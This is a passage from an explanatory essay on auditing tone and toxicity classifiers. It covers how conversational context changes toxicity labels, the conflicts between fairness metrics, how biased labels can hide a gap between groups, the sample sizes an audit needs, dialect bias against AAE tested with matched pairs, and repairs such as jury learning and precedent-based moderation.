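The researchers added a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to greater leniency overall rather than better interpretation of the posts. That may be slightly harsh, since the drop was about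 twice as large for reclaimed uses, but an operator who made this change should still expect to miss more real attacks.

The systems date from around 2024, and stronger models may do better. The test was also harder than it looks. Nearly half of the posts came from DynaHate, a collection of text written to fool classifiers. More importantly, the annotators were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic prompt only defined the task. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the models lacking this information about the writer, which a better model could not get from the post either.

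### What the previous comment adds

If a message's meaning depends on its setting, showing a classifier more of that setting ought to help. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) tested this with the preceding comment. In one of its examples, "Great argument!" sounds like praise on its own, but it replies to someone who has just called another person stupid.

Two groups of crowd workers rated the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the thread's title. The two groups' combined labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

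Raters who did not see the context called 11 comments toxic, and raters who saw it called 16 toxic. The two groups disagreed on 13 comments, which is a small share of all comments but a large share of the toxic ones. If the raters who saw the context were right, the others wrongly labeled four comments toxic and missed nine that were. Some of these differences must be noise, because different people rated the two versions and only three rated each comment. But the rise in toxic labels was statistically significant, and it reappeared in a larger sample.

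The team then trained several classifiers on that larger sample of 20,000 comments. Giving the classifiers the previous comment did not improve their results, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues suspect this was because too few comments depended on context. Toxic comments were also rare. Annotators labeled 59 of the 10,000 comments rated without context as toxic, and 151 of the 10,000 rated with it.

A later study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), measured how much each comment's toxicity score changed when raters saw the previous comment. It concluded that the benefit of context may be visible only among comments whose scores change by about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

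An average can hide such a benefit. Suppose 5% of messages depend on context, and a classifier gets 50% of these right without it and 80% with it. Context then raises overall accuracy by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a small test. In a chat where friends tease constantly and 30% of messages depend on context, the same classifier would gain 9 points. So the Wikipedia result doesn't show that a classifier for banter can do without context.

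The previous comment may also be the wrong kind of context. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, list five kinds:

- verbal: the surrounding messages
- situational: the platform, the people's roles and the timing
- cognitive: what people intend and know
- cultural: a community's norms and taboos
- relational: the history between the people involved

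Wikipedia's raters saw a little of the surrounding conversation. Nemotron-3-Super was given whole conversations and still missed half of the toxic ones, so more text alone is evidently not enough to identify toxicity.

Berezin and colleagues go further and argue that text by itself is never toxic. On their account, toxicity arises when a particular audience, in a particular context, perceives a message as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. They rate the perceived violation ν and the stress σ from 0 to 1, and combine them so that the result is zero if either is zero. One option is simply to multiply them:

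toxicity for one person = ν × σ

For a group, the paper proposes measuring a weighted average over its members. It includes no experiment that could conflict with the Wikipedia results.

The weak point of Berezin and colleagues' definition of toxicity is its reliance on stress. Abuse would count for less when the target is used to it, because they may feel little stress. Legitimate dissent would count as toxic when it criticises a project leader in public, because the leader may feel great stress and regard the criticism as a breach of manners. Berezin and colleagues respond that a system should distinguish stress from mere controversy or disapproval, and that a toxicity score shouldn't by itself decide whether a message is removed. They don't specify how a system would tell a leader's hurt pride from harm.

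### The tease in two settings

Suppose someone sends a teasing message in a private team chat, and a helper sends the same message to a customer in a public help thread. A text-only classifier must give both the same score. Berezin and colleagues describe five kinds of context that such a classifier lacks.

| Context | Private team chat | Public help thread | Where the operator could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
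| Verbal | The colleague has just joked about losing an hour to the bug | The customer has just written that their shop has been offline all morning | Earlier messages |
| Situational | Five colleagues can read it | Anyone can read it, and the writer is an official helper | Channel settings, account roles |
| Relational | The two have teased each other for years | The two have never spoken | Message history |
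| Cultural | The team teases and swears freely | Customers expect help without jokes at their expense | A separate written norm for each space |
| Cognitive | Both know that the colleague is an expert | The customer may fear that the insult is meant | Mostly nowhere |

The relational row probably matters most, because the joke depends on a friendship both people can take for granted. The history has to show teasing in both directions. If a manager calls a junior colleague a clown every week and the junior never does it back, years of such messages are evidence of a problem, not friendship.

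The reply to a message would also help show whether it was uncivil, but a junior colleague may laugh because that is the safest response. Silence is even less informative, since a customer may be offended or busy reading logs.

In the running example, the two friends are on the public forum, which falls between the two columns. Suppose the friend being teased sees a slight breach of norms (0.1) and feels no stress (0), which gives a toxicity of 0, while a newcomer reading the thread sees a clearer breach (0.4) and feels some unease (0.3), which gives 0.12. The tease then scores 0 if the operator counts only the person addressed, 0.12 if it counts only onlookers, and 0.06 if it weights them equally. These numbers are invented, but a real score would also depend on whether the rule protects the person addressed or the people watching. The operator has to decide that, because message history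 can't settle it.

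## How to measure whether a tone classifier treats groups equally

Once the forum's operator has decided whose reaction determines whether a message is acceptable, moderators can label any message accordingly. The operator can then count the classifier's errors separately for different groups of writers. Those counts can be compared in several ways, and a classifier can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another.

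### Four standards of equality

Suppose group A sends 9,000 messages and group B, a smaller dialect community, sends 1,000. In both groups 2% of messages break the rule, and the classifier catches 80% of those. It wrongly flags 2% of A's acceptable messages and 5% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that break the rule | 180 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 144 | 16 |
| Acceptable messages | 8,820 | 980 |
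| Of these, flagged | 176 | 49 |
| All flags | 320 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45% | 25% |

The miss rate is 20% for both groups, but the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable messages that get flagged, is two and a half times as high for B as for A. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 45% for A and 25% for B.

The fourth standard, calibration, applies to the score that determines the flag. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of messages that score 0.8 break the rule. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for A and B separately. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items.

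A gap in false-positive rates matters more when penalties add up. Suppose the forum suspends anyone who gets three flags in a month. If errors are independent, someone who writes 50 acceptable messages a month has an 8% chance of suspension in group A and a 46% chance in group B. But errors probably cluster on people who use the dialect most, so some members of group B would have a much higher chance of suspension.

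### Why the standards conflict

In this example the operator could meet all the standards that concern flags. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 2% of B's acceptable messages, precision would rise to 45% for B as well. This works only because both groups break the rule equally often. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects the rates:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

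If one group breaks the rule in a larger share of its messages than another, but the classifier has the same precision and miss rate for both, its false-positive rates for the two groups have to differ.

Suppose 4% of B's messages break the rule, perhaps because B's members mostly post in a channel for arguments about rival products. Group A stays as it was. The operator can now match any two of the three rates to A's, at the expense of the remaining one:

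- With the same false-positive and miss rates as A, B's precision is about 62%, against 45% for A.
- With the same precision and miss rate, B's false-positive rate is 4.1%, about twice A's.
- With the same precision and false-positive rate, the classifier catches only 39% of B's rule-breaking messages, against 80% of A's.

Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be the best of these options, because the alternatives tend to move the harm from one part of a group to another. That seems right for a tone classifier that deletes messages automatically, because writers care about the chance of losing an acceptable message. It is less clear when moderators review the flags. Moderators who learn that flags on group B's messages are usually right may start to approve those flags without reading the messages closely.

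Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance. Acceptable messages, to put it in terms of the forum, should have the same average score in both groups, and so should rule-breaking ones. Call these averages x and y. Calibrated scores must average p over the whole group, so

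(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is a perfect classifier, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the division fails. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal rates of rule-breaking or nearly perfect prediction, so an operator can't avoid the conflict by accepting small violations.

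Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, software that rates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that the ratings had equal precision for both groups. Both claims were true, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

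If both groups are equally polite, the theorem doesn't justify a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of B's messages and 2% of A's. An operator who cites the theorem to defend that gap needs evidence that B actually breaks the rule more often, and that evidence comes from labels.

### Biased labels can hide the gap

In the original example, 2% of messages in each group break the rule. Suppose the annotators who label the test messages don't know B's dialect well, and the same words that misled the classifier lead them to mislabel 30 of the 49 wrongly flagged messages as rude.

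Those 30 messages now count as correct flags. The test set appears to contain 50 rule-breaking messages from B instead of 20, and 950 acceptable ones instead of 980. The measured false-positive rate for B is 19 in 950, or 2%, the same as for A. The measured catch rate rises from 16 in 20 to 46 in 50, or 92%, and precision rises from 25% to 71%. The auditor concludes that the classifier serves B at least as well as A on every measure, and that B's members break the tone rules two and a half times as often.

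Some of the crowd workers in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues may have made the same kind of mistake. Random errors do less damage. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if annotators mislabel both groups at the same rates, a classifier with equal error rates on the faulty labels also has equal catch rates on the true ones. When annotators mislabel one group more, training a classifier to satisfy a fairness constraint can create a "false impression of fairness". In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), deliberately flipping labels in either the training data or the test data changed the measured gaps between groups.

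An operator can at least test how sensitive a fairness result is to biased labels. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, where the labels recorded new arrests rather than new offences. They calculated how the error rates would change with different amounts of label bias, and found that even small biases would be enough to call the original conclusions into question.

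The forum audit found 19 false positives among B's 950 apparently acceptable messages. If the annotators had mislabelled 20 of the 46 messages whose flags were counted as correct, the real false positive rate would be 39 in 970, or 4%, double A's. So mislabelling 20 messages in 1,000 would be enough to hide a twofold gap. The operator could ask people who know the dialect to reread just those 46 messages, which would take perhaps half an hour.

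### How many messages an audit needs

Even with perfect labels, a small sample can miss a real gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide a formula. For two samples of equal size, and false-positive rates of 2% and 5%, it gives

messages per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so one audit in five will miss the gap. Smaller gaps need much larger samples because the gap is squared in the denominator. Telling a 2% false positive rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 messages per group, all of them acceptable, because rule-breaking messages can't be false positives.

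The operator should sample equal numbers of acceptable messages from each group, rather than sampling at random from all traffic. Only a tenth of the messages come from B, so a random sample would need about 4,300 acceptable messages to detect the same gap, compared with 1,170 split evenly between the groups.

Comparing miss rates takes far more data because rule-breaking messages are rare. To tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%, the operator needs about 290 rule-breaking messages per group. If 2% of messages break the rule, that means labelling about 14,500 messages from each group. If group B sends 1,000 messages a month, collecting that many takes more than a year.

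Measuring a gap precisely takes more data than detecting it. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) simulated two groups with catch rates of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up a fifth of all cases, and a fifth of each group's cases were positive. A 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point required at least 96,000 labelled cases.

Unlabelled messages can make the audit somewhat more precise. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, used a small labelled set to estimate the missing labels in a much larger one. In two audits of medical data, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, which is roughly what doubling the number of labels would do. The method would not correct biased labels, since it would presumably extend the annotators' bias to the unlabelled messages.

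The share of messages flagged can be measured without labels. In the example, the classifier flags 3.6% of A's messages and 6.5% of B's. This difference doesn't prove unfairness, since B's messages could be ruder, but it is a reason to look further.

A small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies auditing their own systems may want to reverse the usual test and assume a gap exists unless the data rule it out. An operator with only 100 messages from group B then could not claim that its classifier is fair.

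### Comparing many groups

Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served one exaggerates unfairness, because some groups will have lucky samples and others unlucky ones. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with an error rate of exactly 10% in each of ten languages. The gap between the best and worst measured rates averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400.

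The usual way to put a margin of error around such a figure is the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random many times and recalculates the gap each time. It doesn't work well here either. Because the gap can't be negative, the bootstrap's 95% interval never included a true gap of zero in the simulations. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

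Sabadin and colleagues propose measuring how large a gap between languages chance alone would produce. Software shuffles the outcomes among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and records the gap after every shuffle. The operator then reports the observed gap, the average shuffled gap, and how often shuffling produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. The report should also give the error rate of the worst-served language with its margin of error.

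They applied this to the larger Qwen3Guard model in their eleven-language test. Its false-positive rates differed by up to 11.2 points across languages, slightly less than the average gap of 11.6 that shuffling produced. The gap in miss rates was 68.6 points, against 23.5 from shuffling, so the model did miss more hate in some languages than in others.

The shuffling has to keep related cases together. Sabadin and colleagues built their test cases from sentence templates, with only about 20 templates per language for implicit hate. Ten versions of the same sentence with different group names give much less information than ten different sentences. When the researchers treated each template as a unit, the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the cases were independent.

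*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the gap between the best and worst groups, along with several other common measures, overstates differences between groups, especially when some groups are small. Lum and colleagues prefer the variance of the groups' rates because it is simple to correct. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so the sampling variance can be subtracted. Suppose the measured false-positive rates for ten languages have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and each rate is based on 100 cases, with a sampling error of about 3 points. The corrected standard deviation is √(3.6² − 3²), or about 2 points. They add a second correction for the extra noise that the bootstrap introduces. On a real dataset about incomes, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, and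 the corrected one didn't.

A correction can't make up for having too little data. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, with a baseline error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same probability takes about 800 cases per language.

### Matched pairs

Real messages from two groups differ in topic, mood and setting as well as in dialect. A matched pair expresses the same thing in both dialects, which removes most of the other differences. For the tease ("Bruh, you a clown lol. You been had the fix, it's right there in your logs."), the partner could be "Dude, you're a clown lol. You've had the fix for ages, it's right there in your logs." If the classifier flags only one, the dialect changed the result. Both versions should get the same label, so both sets contain the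 same share of violations and the standards of fairness no longer conflict. The operator also doesn't need to know anything about its users.

Most pairs will get the same decision for both versions, so the standard analysis, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that got different decisions. Suppose the classifier flags 40 out of 500 pairs only in the AAE version and 15 only in the standard version. If dialect didn't matter, the 55 would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The sample size is the number of pairs, and running the classifier repeatedly on the same pairs doesn't increase it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label 20 pairs of messages for toxicity and anger, 50 times each, but averaged the answers for each text and based its main test on the 20 pairs.

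*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used this design to test filters for image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. One small open-source filter wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32% in AAE and 44% in Chicano English. The rate in Jamaican English was 8%, so a filter's error rate in one dialect doesn't predict its error rate in another.

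Two checks support the result. Another model translated the prompts back into Standard American English, and their toxicity and meaning had hardly changed. Kim and colleagues also added random typos to copies of the original prompts until a similarity model scored them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos left the filter's false-positive rate almost unchanged, so the filter was responding to something about the dialects and not just to unusual text.

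### Where the dialect text comes from

The weakness of matched pairs is that whoever writes the second version may change more than the dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) found that this happened in a popular collection of 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers rewrote in Standard American English. The workers were told to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the text more formal. They were also told to keep swear words other than one racial slur, but in over 10% of the pairs the AAE tweet has more swear words than its rewrite.

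This flaw is particularly serious for tone, because an audit of a rule against swearing would count some correct flags as bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) still uses the collection and treats the pairs as having the same intent, though it acknowledges that they may not reflect the diversity within either variety. Operators who use the pairs should first remove those in which the swearing differs.

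Language models can easily produce new pairs, and researchers disagree about how well the models write the dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers rated sentences that a model had converted into AAE at about 8 out of 10 for realism. Human judges in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) found model-written AAE broadly similar to human-written AAE and, on average, not mocking. But when *Finding A Voice* (2025) asked models to write as a middle-aged African American woman, annotators noted that most sounded like a young man. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found stereotyped content in model-written AAE, expressed more positively than in human text.

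That positive tone could make a biased classifier look fair, because a classifier is unlikely to flag cheerful messages in any dialect. Exaggerated slang could make a fair classifier look biased. In one of Kim and colleagues' pairs, a boy's "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the filter's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The rewrite added slang as well as dialect, and either could have caused the increase. Approval by a few speakers only partly solves the problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) had two native speakers check model-written Nigerian English, but notes that the features still reflect what a model has learned about the variety.

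Harvey and colleagues recommend rule-based software instead when auditors can't get text from speakers. They used Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical features that linguists have documented for each dialect, and found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, incorrectly answered 6% of questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?" but 69% when the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?" This tests usefulness, not tone, but it shows how precisely auditors can locate a fault with matched pairs. Multi-VALUE changes grammar and some spelling but not vocabulary, so it would miss the effect of words such as "bruh". It also left many Chicano English questions unchanged.

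Text from speakers themselves is the best option, but it still needs care. Most AAE text in such research comes from social media or hip-hop lyrics, which *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes as often stylised or performative. A forum's own old threads are a better source. Real messages also include things that people writing matched pairs wouldn't think of, such as jokes that develop over several replies. An audit should therefore use matched pairs to test whether dialect causes errors and real messages to measure how often errors happen.

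People who belong to the community concerned and know the forum should label the real messages. Sabadin and colleagues ask evaluators to state who labelled the data, how they relate to the community and how they resolved disagreements. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether equal error rates reflect a fair classifier or annotators who share its mistakes.

### When the operator doesn't know who wrote a message

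An audit of real messages needs to sort them by group, but few forums ask their users about race or dialect. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) reports interviews with 38 practitioners, who often lacked access to the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias. Some were legally required to collect such data, while others weren't allowed to see any personal data.

A common alternative is to guess users' groups from proxies such as location or behaviour. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes how proxies make it possible to estimate gaps between groups but introduce errors. Suppose a dialect detector recognises 80% of B's messages and mistakes 5% of A's for B's. If its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured false-positive rates will be 3.9% for the messages it assigns to B and 2.1% for the rest, a gap of less than 2 points when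 the true gap is 3. If the detector and the classifier both react to the same words, however, the gap could look larger than it is. An operator can't tell which has happened without checking the detector against the groups that some users report for themselves.

Guessing which groups users belong to also reduces their privacy. A forum that stores a probable race beside each username creates a sensitive record that users never agreed to and that could leak. The guess will sometimes be wrong, but a correct guess could be more dangerous for some groups, such as gay users.

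*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how LinkedIn tries to reduce this risk. LinkedIn estimates members' race and ethnicity from their surnames, their locations and a small survey in which members reported their own. It uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published figures reveal little about any one person. A forum where people post under pseudonyms has no surnames to work with, and a small operator may not have the engineers to build such a system.

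A voluntary survey seems a better choice for most operators. People who answer may not be typical of their group, but the operator can ask permission, use the answers only for the audit and delete them afterwards. An audit could also sort messages by dialect features without guessing anything about the writers. It would then measure how the classifier treats text with those features. This is a narrower question than how it treats Black users, but it is the one the classifier's designers can act on most directly.

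### Fair because it flags nothing

An audit that counts only false positives would rate a program that never flags anything as perfectly fair. The word list in the eleven-language test flagged nothing in romanised Hindi. The three guard models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, flagging fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language but missing more implicit hate, between 40% and 77%.

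Kim and colleagues found a milder case in OpenAI's Moderation API. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.3% of harmless prompts in every dialect, but it caught 30% of the harmful prompts in Standard American English, 27% in AAE and 25% in Jamaican English. These differences are small, and the prompts were requests for images rather than insults, but comparing false positives alone would not have revealed them.

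On a forum, misses often harm the same community as false positives, because people in a dialect community write to one another. If the classifier misses insults in B's dialect, B's members read most of them. The operator therefore needs to include rule-breaking messages in that dialect in its test. At 20 in every 1,000 messages, finding enough will take a long time. The operator could pay members of the community to write some, including put-downs that contain no rude words.

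## Whose judgment to enforce, and which repairs work

Auditors can count a classifier's errors only after somebody has decided which labels are correct. If the forum pays members of a dialect community to label test messages, it has already chosen their judgment over that of other customers, some of whom will find the same messages rude.

### Five possible judges

Five parties have some claim to decide whether a message is rude: its writer, the person it addresses, their community, the average annotator and the operator. The table shows a guess at how each would judge the forum's three messages.

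| Judge | Blunt request | Tease | Put-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | Keep | Keep | Keep, if the writer meant it kindly |
| The person addressed | Depends on the helper | Keep | Remove |
| The forum's regulars | Keep, since they see many like it | Keep | Remove, if they know her experience |
| The average annotator, without the thread | Could go either way | Remove | Keep |
| The operator, with the thread | Keep | Keep | Remove |

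Judging a message by its writer's intention protects the customer whose English is blunt and the two friends. But it also excuses every put-down whose writer meant well, and anyone accused of an insult can call it a joke. Intention seems a better guide to the penalty than to whether to remove the message. A moderator can remove the put-down and still treat its writer as someone who made a mistake.

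The person addressed knows the relationship and bears most of the harm. But relying on their reaction, like relying on Berezin and colleagues' stress score, would let a thin-skinned helper get the blunt request removed and would fail to protect people who are used to abuse. The regulars know which jokes are normal on the forum, but when they disagree, a vote lets the largest faction decide.

Most training data record the average annotator's judgment, because average annotators have no stake in the quarrel and cost little. On these messages it is the worst of the five judgments, because enforcing it removes teasing and keeps put-downs. An operator who buys a ready-made scorer will mostly be enforcing this judgment.

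The operator is responsible for the forum and can read the thread, but it also has its own interests, such as removing angry posts about a price rise. It can rely on different people's judgment for different kinds of remark. For example, it could leave banter up unless the person addressed objects, but use its own judgment for put-downs, because their targets may leave without complaining.

### One code of manners or many

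The best argument for letting operators write their own tone norms is that a support group for grieving parents and a chat room for a fighting game can't sensibly share a rule about mockery. A single global standard would have to treat one group's manners as normal, and it could misjudge many polite people, as the Persian taxi driver's offer and the Korean verb ending show.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at Spotify worry that companies will settle on simple, uniform rules because language models struggle with subtle ones. They compare this danger to the Television Code, a set of guidelines for American broadcasters in the 1950s and 1960s that pushed local stations toward mainstream norms.

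Letting operators write the rules removes only part of this danger. If a thousand operators each write "be respectful", the same few models will determine what counts as respectful for all of them, creating a global standard that nobody wrote. Operators can avoid this only by spelling out what they want.

The case against operator-defined norms is that a neutral-sounding rule can still enforce the majority's manners on everyone. Under "Keep it professional", customers who already write like the operator's staff can write as usual, while customers who write in AAE have to translate their messages first. On the forum, a classifier may remove the AAE tease and keep "Dude, you're a clown lol", although the rule never mentions dialect.

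Defenders can reply that everyone faces the same rule, that people adjust their register at work all the time, that strangers need some shared style, and that unhappy users may leave. OpenAI relied on a version of that last point in its October 2025 Model Spec, where it gave operators "broad latitude" and expected those with overly restrictive rules to lose to competitors. Competition does little to protect a group that makes up a tenth of the customers, and it doesn't protect employees whose employer chose the chat tool.

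The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Communities differ in which acts they tolerate, such as teasing, swearing or harsh criticism, and the operator seems the right party to decide which to allow. Whether "you a clown" and "you're a clown" are the same act is a question about English, which the operator's preferences can't settle. So an operator may ban teasing, but it has no comparable claim to ban it in only one dialect. Most of the repairs below try to enforce the operator's choice of acts without treating dialects differently.

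### Repairing the training data

Some repairs keep the biased labels and change how the classifier learns from them. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a second network to predict from the classifier's internal representations whether a tweet was in AAE, and trained the classifier to detect toxicity while making that prediction harder. This substantially reduced the false-positive rate for AAE and barely affected overall performance.

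In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried methods that discount what a classifier could learn from shortcuts such as swear words, and methods that filter the training examples. Both had limited success in preventing biased behaviour. The team then used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets in African American English into white-aligned English, and relabelled the original tweets based on how a classifier judged the translations. Although these labels were machine-generated, they weakened the link between dialect and toxicity more effectively than the debiasing methods did.

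That ordering makes sense, since a method that trusts the labels can only work around their mistakes. But translation would probably not correct the label on the tease. "Dude, you're a clown lol" still contains an insult, so a text-only classifier might well classify the translation as toxic, and the original's label would stay the same. Translation removes the penalty for "you a" and "been had" but not for friendly insults.

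The cost of a repair depends on who controls the data. A developer that trains a scorer can relabel its data automatically for little money, or pay dialect speakers to do it better. The forum's operator can't do either with a scorer it rents, and a policy-conditioned classifier has no set of tone labels for the operator to correct.

### Choosing the annotators and counting their votes

A developer can avoid some bad labels by hiring annotators from the affected community. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared pools of African American, LGBTQ and other raters, and found that raters' identity made a significant difference to how they rated comments that mentioned identity groups.

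Race alone is a poor qualification for annotators, however, since Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white annotators on harmless AAE posts. To judge the tease, an annotator needs to know the dialect and how regulars on technical forums joke with one another. Recruiting such people costs more than hiring a general crowd, and they would have to spend their days reading abuse aimed at their own community.

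Majority voting can then cancel the benefit. If one annotator in ten speaks AAE and five random annotators label each message, AAE speakers are the majority on fewer than 1% of messages. On the other messages, their view prevails only when enough of the other annotators share it.

Jury learning lets an operator choose whose ratings count, instead of using the majority vote. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual annotator in a large dataset would rate a comment. The operator describes a jury of twelve, for example one with six seats for Black jurors. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and returns the typical verdict. Moderators of online communities who designed their own juries chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

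The makeup of a jury can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. For example, if 90% of AAE speakers on the forum would keep the tease and 30% of other people would, a 12-person jury with one AAE speaker would cast an average of 0.9 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.2 votes to keep it, so the message would usually be removed. With six AAE speakers, the average would be 5.4 + 1.8 = 7.2 votes, and the message would usually stay.

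The 14% therefore measures how much the choice of judges changes the decisions. It doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because there is no neutral set of labels to check them against. It would probably be lower on ordinary forum traffic, where most messages are plainly fine. A simulated juror is a prediction from a limited number of past ratings and some facts about the person. Since people within a country differ far more than countries differ from one another, a seat labelled "Black juror" may hide most of the variation that matters.

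Modelling people separately can also show where they would disagree. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) found in *Dealing with Disagreements* that a model with a separate output for each annotator did at least as well as one trained on majority labels. The spread of its predictions also matched actual disagreement among annotators better than the usual confidence measures did. An operator could send the messages with the widest spread to a moderator.

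### Acts, examples and precedents

An easier option for an operator with a policy-conditioned classifier is to replace "rude or condescending" with a list of acts. The forum might prohibit calling a stranger stupid or suggesting, unasked, that someone isn't competent to use the product, but allow insults between people who regularly trade them. Each entry would include one example that breaks the rule and one that doesn't, with some of the acceptable examples in AAE and some in the English of non-native speakers.

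Palla and colleagues tested some of this with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on playlist requests that a music platform's moderators had labelled. Accuracy rose on average as the team added facts and examples to the policy, although some categories gained less than others. A wordier version with similar information did worse than any other style, so padding a policy seems to lower accuracy.

Examples help most when they resemble the message being classified. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, gave a language model a policy on posts that stir up conflict between men and women. The model correctly classified 54.5% of the harmless posts, and 72.2% when it was also given similar posts that moderators had already labelled.

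The team's own system, CaseLaw, goes further and drops the written rule at the moment of decision. Lu and colleagues work for Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app known in English as RedNote. CaseLaw judges a post in four steps:

1. A model extracts the most suspicious passages word for word, along with the post's main claim, topic and type of expression.
2. Another model converts this extract into a list of numbers, so that the software can compare it with a library of past cases.
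3. The software retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough. Cases whose harm is implicit require a closer match.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

When the policy changes, moderators using CaseLaw relabel the affected cases without changing the models. The team tested this on 50,000 posts that 20 expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels, then revised the policy so that 10,000 labels changed. CaseLaw's recall, the share of posts at each level that it labels correctly, averaged 83.9% across the levels before the revision and 82.8% after. For the best alternative, a trained classifier that also looks up examples, average recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1%.

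The size of that fall makes the comparison less impressive. A classifier that ignored the revision would still correctly classify 78.6% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, or 63% of all posts, and it would get another 1% or so right by luck. That is close to the rival's 66.1%, so the rival apparently made little use of the new policy. The test shows that updating the library works, but not that the library would beat a classifier retrained on the new labels.

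Updating the library also takes work, since about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases would have needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly. A small forum has far fewer labelled messages than that. CaseLaw also assigned some level of risk to about 12% of harmless posts, which is too many for a system that deletes messages automatically.

Precedents are attractive for enforcing a tone norm mainly because moderators can inspect them. Suppose the forum's library contains a dozen old teases in AAE that moderators wrongly removed. A new tease will probably land near them and be voted a violation, just as a scorer trained on bad labels would probably flag it. But moderators can see which cases decided the outcome and correct them the same afternoon. Lu and colleagues warn that groups of nearly identical cases amplify shared labelling errors, and they recommend keeping the library varied and balanced.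 They don't report whether CaseLaw makes more mistakes for some groups of writers than others, and they tested it on conflict between the sexes, which only partly overlaps with rudeness.

### Telling the classifier about dialect

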